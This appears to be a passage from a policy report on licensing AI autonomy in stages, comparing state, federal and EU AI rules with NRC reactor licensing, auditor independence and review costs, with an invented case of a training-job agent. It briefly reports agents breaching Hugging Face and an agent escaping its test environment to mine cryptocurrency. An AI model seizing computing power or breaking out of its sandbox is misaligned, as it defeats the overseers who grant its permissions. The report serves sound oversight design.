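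Under the emergency power, the state could order a company to halt a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people would lose control (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate what happened.

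The report also proposes letting the state limit how much AI developers use AI to build more AI. In his commentary *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, podcast host Wiblin explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that AI systems use for AI research. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom*, quotes the report's advice against imposing such a cap immediately, but the campaign wants lawmakers to impose one now.

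None of this was law on December 2. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had asked for legislation before he left office. But a legislative expert explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the old legislature's unfinished bills had all died on November 30. The new legislature had scheduled only a short organizing session for December 7, followed by a recess until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. The expert thought a special session in December was unlikely.

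CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order to prepare state agencies for them. Becerra has promised standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research.

A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds majority in both houses, lawmakers could make it effective as soon as the governor signs it. A law passed in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ends, according to Wiblin and the state constitution, although CalMatters suggests it would take effect immediately.

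### The other laws, bills and promises

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The act would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by verification organizations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

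Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Democrats won both houses in November, but when the new Congress opens in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

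Anthropic has shared its own draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an early draft that would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours. The bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting.

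Illinois has gone further than New York or California in making audits compulsory. Starting January 1, 2028, its SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of each large developer, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and give the full report to state officials on request. The state attorney general can seek penalties.

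New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that large developers must register, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has also founded a center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems.

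The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, is only a promise. Its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, pledged to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

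In the table, "open" means that published accounts of a measure don't settle the point. The NRC is there for comparison.

| Measure | Who assesses | Who pays | Access | When | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor license | NRC staff | The applicant, through fees to the agency | Records, staff and the plant itself | Before construction, before operation and during it | No until approved |
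| California SB 813 | Verification organizations that meet state requirements | The developer that hires one | By agreement | When the developer chooses | Yes |
| California's November report | Licensed verification organizations | Developers | Enough for a full assessment, with unredacted findings for the state | Training, development and deployment | Yes until the state or a court stops it |
| FRONTIER Act | Verification organizations | Open | Open | Open | Yes, with duties to disclose and undergo review |
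| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Open | Open | Regularly | Yes until a federal judge stops it |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | The developer, presumably | Open | Once a year from 2028 | Yes, with penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | A state office, with help from the Binghamton center | Donations and capital for the center | Open | When the office reviews the published framework | Yes, with penalties |
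| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | Documents and, if needed, the model and its source code | Mainly once the model is on the market | Yes until the Commission stops it |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Open | Open | Open | Yes |

None of the AI measures requires a developer to wait for approval. Even the California report, which comes closest to covering a system's whole life, requires verification but does not make each stage depend on approval. A proposed ballot initiative, which California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would create an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies, resembling the NRC at least in form.

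AI companies have asked for some regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for SB 813, AB 1405 and mandatory federal rules, including common standards for when development should slow or stop. His proposals do not include a license, so a company can support all of them and still expect to decide for itself whether to approve each stage of autonomy.

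### Who has to persuade whom

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or badly injure over 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, whereas a company that wants to run a reactor has to persuade the NRC.

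The difference between a licensing body and a judge matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a licensing body approves a handover step only if it puts the chance of a disaster below 5 percent, while a judge stops the step only if a disaster is more likely than not. If experts estimate the chance at 20 percent, the licensing body refuses the step but the judge lets it go ahead. They disagree whenever the estimate lies between 5 and 50 percent, which is probably common for a new kind of system. The actual legal tests are less exact than these numbers.

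The default also affects how much evidence exists. The developer controls the model, the logs and most of the tests. A license applicant has a reason to investigate its own system thoroughly, since the regulator can refuse the license if evidence is missing. If the government has to prove the danger instead, missing evidence helps the developer. Anthropic's draft partly counters this by requiring tests and outside evaluators, but the government would still have to build its case largely on others' findings.

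The agents in the Hugging Face breach did far less than a billion dollars' worth of damage, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed reached the draft's thresholds. Because the draft covers risk as well as actual harm, the government could still argue that agents able to break into one company might next attack a hospital or a power grid. But it would have to show that such an attack was foreseeable and near, and it would have to act quickly. The breach lasted only about three days, so an evaluator who used the full 72 hours to report an imminent danger might have reported it after the breach was over.

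California's emergency power is faster because the company would have to go to court, and its model would stay off in the meantime. Wiblin describes a further power that comes close to licensing. Companies would have to prove that they comply with the standards, and if one could not, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. The company would then need approval to continue, but only after somebody had found a problem.

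There are serious reasons to make the government prove its case. A licensing body can block something useful for years through caution or incompetence. An administration that can dismiss commissioners could also use licensing to punish a company it dislikes or to protect a rival. Courts are a safeguard against this. Most products also reach the market without individual permission. Wiblin expects companies to challenge California's rules on grounds that include free speech and due process. The free speech challenge might be stronger against requiring a permit to publish a model's weights than against requiring one to let an agent move money.

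Whether a company needs approval before it proceeds can depend on how much damage a mistake would do before anyone could reverse it. For the payments agent, with its €500 limit, it makes sense for the regulator to let the company proceed and step in if there is a problem. A model that can break into other companies' computers may have done its damage before a judge reads the file, so its developer should need approval first.

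California could turn its verification scheme into a license by adding a short provision that bars a developer from beginning the next stage until the state has accepted a verification organization's report. The political change would be much larger than the change in wording, because officials would share the blame for every approval and delay.

### Auditors whom the developer chooses

Most of these measures rely on private assessors, and a developer can usually choose its own. Rif Saurous of METR testified at a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to the news site CalMatters.

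He is referring to access rather than fees. A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get the next model, or may get it only a week before release with half the logs missing. NPR also describes the relationship as lopsided, with evaluators working without a common set of rules.

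Auditors also face financial pressure to be lenient. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about assessors who own shares in an AI company or hope to work there later. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, but if the ban doesn't cover the audit fee, a strict auditor can still lose its largest client.

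Inspections can be sound even when industry pays for them. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. An inspector who also insures the boiler loses money if it explodes, and so has good reason to inspect it carefully. An AI evaluator that misses a danger normally loses only some reputation.

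Reactor companies also pay for their own reviews, because the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees. But they can't choose another regulator, and individual reviewers gain nothing by pleasing them. So who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays.

According to CalMatters, the California report recommends that the state license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies. If the state assigned auditors, developers would still pay them but could no longer reward a lenient one with the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose.

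An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence for this kind of reform. Factory owners there chose the auditors who measured their pollution. For one group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, while other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, according to the results published in 2013. The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not have this effect. Repeating a test of an AI model is also much harder than measuring smoke a second time.

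Assigned auditors would need a legal right of access, since a developer could otherwise accept an audit and provide very little. They would also need to talk to the developer's staff without putting anyone's job at risk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed one dismissed employee's account. Even if OpenAI is right, setting rules in advance for what employees may tell an evaluator would prevent such disputes. The California report would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

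Independence doesn't make an assessor competent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make sure results are informative about a model's behavior outside the settings in which evaluators tested it. Wiblin says there are also too few qualified evaluators to examine every large developer in depth. If only three organizations can assess a certain danger, and two of them have recently worked for the developer, the state can assign only one without recent ties to it.

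### Separating the assessment from the decision

A verification organization can judge whether a test was sound, but it shouldn't decide how much risk the public must accept. An AI approval procedure could separate these two jobs, as the NRC does, with a private evaluator doing some of the work that agency staff do at the NRC.

A developer that wanted its agents to use the internet unsupervised would apply to the public body and pay a fixed fee. The body would assign an evaluator, who would send the same unredacted findings to the body and the developer on the same day, so that the developer could correct errors but not remove conclusions. The body would publish its decision with reasons, leaving out only what would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Until then, the existing operating envelope would remain in force. The developer could appeal a refusal to a court, and the public advocate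 could appeal an approval.

The body would still need a few engineers and inspectors of its own to notice when an evaluator's report is poor. The state also can't judge whether to revoke a license if it depends on the license holder for all its technical knowledge. These staff could repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests, make unannounced visits to developers, and check that an agent still has only the tools and permissions its approval allows.

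## What approval costs, who objects and how it can be avoided

A body with its own engineers and assigned evaluators costs money, and companies have to wait for its decisions. The NRC publishes figures on both, which give a first idea of how much money and time staged approval might take for AI.

### What a nuclear review costs

In September 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for TVA's planned small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. The review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Utility Dive reported that the review could have run into 2028 on the agency's generic schedule. In November the NRC issued a permit for Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, less than 20 months after the application. The NRC met its 18-month schedule for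 that review, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Both plants still need an operating license, and that review can take up to 36 months.

Applicants pay for the hours that NRC staff spend on their applications. The table multiplies the hours in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) by the 2024 hourly rate of $317. Outside contractors cost extra.

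| Type of review | Average staff hours | Average cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| License amendment | 263 | $83,000 | $9,500 to $577,000 |
| Early site permit, which approves a location | 29,104 | $9.2 million | $4.6 million to $20.6 million |
| Combined license | 89,261 | $28.3 million | $14.0 million to $56.5 million |
| Design certification, which approves a standard design for reuse | 179,395 | $56.9 million | $34.2 million to $81.5 million |

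Handing over more autonomy to an AI is most like amending a reactor's license, because it changes one condition of an existing permission. An average amendment takes less than one six-hundredth as many hours as a design certification, so approving autonomy in stages need not require a full review each time. But that average includes many routine changes. Entergy waited two and a half years for an amendment to increase Vermont Yankee's power.

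Preparing an application usually costs far more than the fees. NuScale Power, which got the NRC's first design approval for a small modular reactor, says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor on its application. The application ran to 12,000 pages, and NuScale gave the auditors more than two million further pages. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) credits the approval to more than $400 million of government funding, which may overlap with NuScale's figure.

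The NRC's review of NuScale's reactor design took the planned 42 months, but it was harder than it had to be. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), NuScale applied before it had finished testing the valves of its emergency cooling system. The tests led to design changes during the review, and the staff spent many extra hours on the new material.

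It is hard to say how much of the $500 million was due to licensing, since NuScale would have had to test its valves anyway. Bradford (2015) makes the same point for the NRC in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, about a rumor that a license costs $800 million. Most of that sum was for developing and testing a reactor, while the designers of recent large reactors had paid $50 million to $75 million in fees. An AI developer would also do much of its testing without a regulator. Licensing would add the paperwork, the wait, and any tests the developer would otherwise have skipped.

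### How the NRC has become faster

Some of the improvement came from changing the procedure. The hearing that the law requires even when nobody objects used to delay a license by about six months. Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, reports that in 2024 the Commission began conducting it mostly in writing, with a target of about eight weeks. Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have also paid the NRC a reduced rate of $148 an hour.

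President Trump's 2025 order added deadlines and led to more than 25 sets of rule changes. One July 2026 proposal would replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle with a graded approach but keep the linear no-threshold model.

In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) see real progress but worry about making so many changes at once, because staff and companies need years to learn new rules. They want Congress to drop the uncontested hearing and fund more of the NRC's work from taxes. They also warn that an understaffed agency can meet a short deadline by delaying the date when the countdown starts.

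### Did licensing stop American nuclear power?

People who blame licensing can point to how sharply approvals slowed. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, after the caseload had grown sixfold and the staff by only half. A court then ordered an environmental review for every license, which added about two years to the pending cases. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first unit got its operating license six years after its construction permit, and the second got its license after 13 years.

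In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that tightening regulation quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant during the 1970s, not counting inflation. Longer construction roughly doubled the cost, and the extra labor and materials doubled it again.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, put more weight on how companies built the plants. Expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, labor productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

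Cohen probably blames regulation for too much, because he attributes nearly all the delay and extra work to it. But some of the supervision that Eash-Gates and colleagues count separately from hardware exists because regulators demand inspections and records, so their figures don't rule out regulation as a cause of higher costs.

Demand also mattered. Orders for new reactors had slowed before the Three Mile Island accident. Companies applied again in the 2000s, but then recession and cheap gas removed the reason to build. The NRC completed combined license reviews for 14 reactors, and only two of those run today. Clinch River has a permit but no construction date, and Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott. Approval alone doesn't get a plant built, although the safety rules are one reason plants cost so much that their owners hesitate.

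Designers of an AI approval procedure should separate the cost of waiting for a decision from the cost of meeting the standard. More staff and better scheduling can reduce the first without changing the second. The nuclear licensing record also suggests that changing the standard partway through is especially expensive, so the approving body should fix the tests for a handover step before the company starts collecting evidence for it.

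### Earlier proposals to license AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Between his two statements, researchers developed several schemes for approving AI models.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, with licensing as one way to enforce the standards. They think a license is justified only for the riskiest activities.

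*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a system in which only the largest projects would need approval, once before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterward. The second decision would rest on experiments with the finished model, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on trials of a drug.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes requirements that get stricter as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would only have to register the training of a system strong in two of them. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety and security plan before training began.

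| Proposal | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly a license | A license for the most capable models |
| Salvador | Approval for the largest runs | Approval based on experiments |
| Aguirre | Nothing, registration or approval, depending on the system | An approved safety case for stronger systems |

Aguirre comes closest to requiring approval for autonomy, since autonomy is one of his three properties. But he too would have the authority decide before a system is released, so its users could later hand more over to it without a new decision.

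### No agreed standard to license against

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, thinks approval has worked well for drugs, which makes his criticism worth taking seriously. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug approval would fit AI badly. It is hard to say where an AI product begins and ends, whereas a drug is a definite substance. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and many parties share responsibility for a system between training and use.

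They do not rule out approval, but they expect governments to learn from milder forms of regulation and better tests first. The early reactor regulators also had to decide before they had detailed standards, which is how the plant near Detroit got its permit despite their own advisers' doubts.

The objection is much weaker for a narrow handover step. For example, a company can set a limit of €10,000 a year on losses from forged invoices, and a reviewer can check whether the limit is met, whereas no one can say what it means for a general-purpose model to be safe. Staged approval could begin with such cases, although standards would still be missing for general-purpose models, which could do the most damage.

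### Protection for large firms

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the market. If a few approved models then ran everywhere, one weakness would affect everyone who used them. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He fears that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would also concentrate political power.

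Regulators can favor large firms without being corrupt. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) used a mathematical model to show that even a regulator who only wants to learn about products can end up favoring early and established applicants.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, which works better for a rule about training than for handover steps. A company that spends $300 million on a training run can afford a review, but the applicant for a handover step may be a firm with one clerk. At the price of an average NRC amendment, permission to let the agent pay small invoices could cost more than the clerk's yearly salary.

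So the body would have to approve common steps for whole groups of users. The NRC does this with some measuring devices that contain radioactive material. The manufacturer needs its own license, while the buyer may use the device under a general license if it follows the published conditions. A maker of payments agents could get approval for a standard version with a €500 limit, and any firm could use that version without a separate review. This would help small firms, but it would also spread any fault that the review had missed, a risk that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. The body could reduce this risk by capping the total amount that all users of one version may pay through it before the body checks it again.

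### Regulators who know less than applicants

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical and institutional capacity for licensing. David Victor's warning about reviewers who don't know what they are looking for applies here too.

Nuclear developers have the same complaint. In a comment on Bradford's post, Rod Adams, who had founded a reactor company, objected that an innovative firm might have to pay the NRC $5,600 an hour while teaching 20 of the agency's staff how a new design works.

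A regulator does not need to know as much as the applicant, because the applicant has to persuade it. The regulator needs to recognize a missing test or a weak argument. During the NuScale review, the NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues. One concerned boron, a neutron absorber in the cooling water. If boron collected in the wrong place after the emergency cooling started, the chain reaction might restart. NuScale changed its design several times, sometimes on its own and sometimes in response to questions from the NRC's staff.

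This reply depends on the applicant understanding its own product. NuScale's engineers could calculate where the boron would go. An AI developer often can't explain why its model did something, so it may be unable to answer the reviewer's question. The body can then still refuse approval, or approve only a step whose limits keep any harm small.

### Benefits lost while waiting

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. Older evidence from medicine supports a milder version of this claim. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell by more than half after a 1962 law required proof that drugs work. But an FDA reviewer had spared many American children from severe birth defects by refusing to approve thalidomide without better evidence.

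With staged approval, the company loses less by waiting because it can keep using the system within its existing limits. A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a higher limit for the payments agent would save €2,000 a month in clerks' time, and the review takes three months and costs €80,000. Including the savings lost during those months, the total cost is €86,000.

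For a limit of €500, the pessimistic estimate of losses from forged invoices was €7,500 a year, so an individual review could not pay for itself in the first year. This is another reason for a general approval. For a limit of €50,000, the estimate was €750,000, and the review would pay for itself in the first year if it prevented at least 12 percent of that loss. The same comparison is much harder for disasters because nobody knows their probability, and a person's view of AI licensing often depends on the probability they assume.

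### Ways round an approval

A rule that applies only when a company sells a model doesn't cover internal models, like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. It could encourage internal use, because a developer that doesn't want to wait for approval can keep its best model internal and sell its work. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem by requiring a license to run a reactor, whether or not the owner sells the electricity.

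Companies can also avoid approval by dividing a large step into small ones. If a 10 percent increase in the payment limit counted as minor, a company could go from €500 to €50,000 in 49 increases without applying. The agent could also stay under a €500 limit by splitting a €900 invoice into two payments of €450. American law makes it a crime to split cash deposits in order to avoid a report to the government. For an AI agent, the body should measure every increase from the last approved limit and count payments to the same supplier together.

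AI developers can move abroad more easily than reactor operators, because a reactor has to stand fairly near its customers. A government can respond by regulating the AI used in its territory, wherever it was developed, as the EU does when it applies its AI rules to foreign developers who sell in Europe. This works for an agent that needs access to a European bank, but not for one that breaks into a European company's computers from abroad.

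Openly released models are the hardest case, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Epoch AI estimates that these models are about four months behind closed ones. If a closed model had to wait 14 months for approval, as Clinch River did, an open model of similar ability could be available about ten months before the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the cost of training to keep falling, so requiring a license to train would stop fewer and fewer people. They would rather strengthen the defenses of whatever an attacker might target.

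Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a license to train a model and weaker against approval of a handover step. A bank can refuse automatic payments from an unapproved agent even if its user downloaded the weights for free. A hospital or a power company can likewise keep unapproved agents out of its own systems. These checks would not stop a criminal who wants an agent for fraud, so approval must supplement the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

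### Reactors without an NRC license

Some test reactors can also legally bypass the NRC, because the Department of Energy can authorize them under its own authority. In 2025 the department started a pilot program that aimed to have three reactors critical by July 4, 2026, and in February 2026 it exempted such projects from detailed environmental review.

Meeting that date would show that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction, possibly at very low power. Its owner would still need an NRC license to sell electricity, and Longstreth and colleagues explain that neither the department's approval nor a period of successful operation is enough to get one. Since December 2025, NRC staff have been able to watch parts of the department's process if the company agrees, so that they know the design before the company applies for a license. The president's order also calls for a faster NRC procedure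 for reactors that the department or the Pentagon has approved.

Under a similar arrangement for AI, a government laboratory could host an agent in a closed network and let an approving body watch the tests. The developer could learn quickly, and the results could support a later application without replacing it. But the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, and a laboratory that also promotes AI should not decide whether the agent it hosts is ready for wider use. Fermi 1's two uneventful years at low power also show that successful tests in a restricted setting can miss a serious fault.

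### Shorter reviews that are still reviews

A company can ask the NRC to decide on one subject at a time by submitting a topical report, for example on a method for calculating how hot the fuel will get. NuScale submitted 14, and the NRC found that they helped settle questions about new features sooner. In *Enabling Nuclear Innovation*, Finan (2016) proposed a staged process that combines such reports with an early statement on whether a design could be licensed. Investors would then learn about a serious problem before paying for the whole design.

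Reusing earlier approvals suits AI well because some safeguards outlast the models they restrain. A bank's payment limit, a sandbox or a tamper-proof log can stay the same through several changes of model. If the licensing body has already approved the bank's limit, the next application only has to show that the company uses it as described. A monitor for bad behavior is less reusable, since a newer model may behave badly in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

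The NRC has also saved time by doing several reviews at once. Finan estimates that legal, management and advisory-committee reviews had sometimes taken about a third of the schedule when done one after another. Running them in parallel cut up to eight months from recent schedules. The reviewers dropped no technical questions, so the change had little downside.

An approving body for AI should do the same. One team could check an agent's permissions while another ran tests and a third read the safety case. All of them must review the same version. If the developer changes the model halfway through, as NuScale changed its valves, the teams will have to repeat much of their work. Saving eight months is also not enough by itself, because the leading model changes about eight times in the 14 months that Clinch River took. Routine handover steps would need decisions within weeks.

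Reusing earlier approvals saves the most work. TVA already had an early site permit for Clinch River, and the NRC could draw on the Canadian regulator's analysis of the same reactor design. For later copies of a reactor, Finan recommends that the advisory committee review only what has changed. But the design has to be mature first. Longstreth and colleagues count 180 small but necessary design changes during construction at Vogtle, each of which had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

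For AI, reuse works best when many companies want the same agent for the same job. The body can examine the standard payments agent once, then check only whether each new kind of setting differs in a way that matters, such as accepting bank details by email. Reuse works poorly across generations of a model, because new weights can change behavior that nobody meant to change. For a new model, the body should reuse the tests and the approved safeguards, but not the old model's pass.

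A deadline is the simplest way to limit delay, but also the riskiest. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but the concern is reasonable, since a reviewer who runs out of time may approve a doubtful case to avoid being late. If an approval body for AI sets deadlines, a system whose review is unfinished at the deadline should stay under its existing limits. The body should also publish how long each application waited before the review period began.

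## A worked application: an AI agent that manages a developer's training jobs

This case is invented, including all the figures for the developer and its computers. An AI developer owns a cluster, a large group of linked computers with chips for training models. Its engineers make about 100 decisions a day about which training jobs to start, stop or give more chips. The developer wants an agent to make these decisions without human sign-off. This kind of work is real, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists overseeing model training among the engineering tasks in building a frontier model.

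The severe error is starting a run that no one authorized. If nobody signs off on individual runs, "authorized" needs a definition. Here, managers approve a monthly plan that gives each project a code, a purpose and a budget of computing time. A run is unauthorized if it serves no project on the plan or exceeds the project's budget. Stopping the wrong job is a lesser error, because engineers can restart it.

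AI agents have taken computing power without permission. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent from a lab associated with Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats "unauthorized resource acquisition" as an indicator of loss of control. On a training cluster, an unauthorized run could also produce a model that nobody knows exists.

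### Two envelopes and four gates

In the small operating envelope, a job may use at most 64 chips for 12 hours. At $3 per chip-hour, one unauthorized run of that size would waste about $2,300. In the full envelope, a job may use 1,000 chips for a week, which would cost $504,000. People still start any larger job. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agent.

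The agent has to pass four gates. After passing a gate, it must work under the new permission for a minimum time, called the hold, before the developer can apply for the next gate.

| Gate | Documents filed | Finding the body must make | Minimum hold | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, before testing | Design, list of permissions, list of hazards, test plan with pass marks | The agent cannot reach anything outside the test cluster, and the tests could reveal an unauthorized run | 30 days | The body's members |
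| Advice only | All test results, including failures; first safety case; plan for checking the reviewers | No proposal can take effect until a person approves it | 30 days and 3,000 clean proposals | A senior official of the body |
| Small envelope | Every proposal and correction, tests of the scheduler's limits, a shutdown drill | The severe error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the limits hold even if the agent ignores them | 90 days and 30,000 clean decisions in total | The body's members |
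| Full envelope | The whole record, an evaluator's audit, proposals for large jobs, results of a week back on advice only | The rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, the record is relevant to large jobs, and the developer can still go back | Approval expires after 12 months | The body's members |

The 90-day hold covers three monthly plans because the agent could go wrong when a project ends or its budget changes. The body has to require these documents by rule. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

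### How far each step may widen

The body has to allow some unchecked decisions before it has proof that the agent is safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same problem for cars, where only large-scale use resolves the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests building confidence in stages, with aircraft as the example. Flight tests can't show that a new type will be safe for its whole service life, but they may justify flying a few aircraft for six months. Experience from those six months then helps to justify flying more aircraft in the next period.

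For the agent, the calculation starts from the upper bound of 3/*n* on the severe error rate after *n* clean decisions. If the agent then makes *m* decisions that nobody checks beforehand, an agent at that bound would make 3*m*/*n* severe errors on average. If the body accepts at most one expected severe error before the next review, then

*3m/n ≤ 1, so m ≤ n/3*

After 3,000 clean proposals, the agent may therefore make 1,000 unchecked decisions. The evaluator examines them afterward, and if they are clean, the record grows to 4,000 and the agent may make another 1,333. If the body accepts three expected errors, *m* can be as large as *n*, and the record doubles with each step.

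| Step | Record if the body accepts one expected error | Record if it accepts three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 5,333 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 7,111 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 9,481 | 48,000 |
| 5 | 12,642 | |
| 6 | 16,856 | |
| 7 | 22,474 | |
| 8 | 29,966 | |

So the record reaches about 30,000 decisions in eight steps under the stricter rule, which accepts one error, and in four under the looser rule, which accepts three. The looser rule saves only four reviews, because at 100 decisions a day the agent needs about 270 days to add 27,000 decisions under either rule. The body uses the stricter rule. A senior official releases these steps, and the job limits stay the same throughout.

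One expected error is a pessimistic figure, but it doesn't guarantee a clean stretch. An agent exactly at the bound would have a 63 percent chance of at least one severe error in the next stretch. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give a formula for the chance that the next *m* decisions are all clean. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, it is about

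*n/(n + m)*

This comes to 75 percent when *m* is a third of *n*, and 50 percent when they are equal. To keep it at 99 percent, the agent could make only about 30 decisions after a clean record of 3,000. The rule of one expected error therefore suits errors that the developer can survive, such as wasting $2,300. If a single error would be irreparable, the body needs a safeguard that works whatever the agent does.

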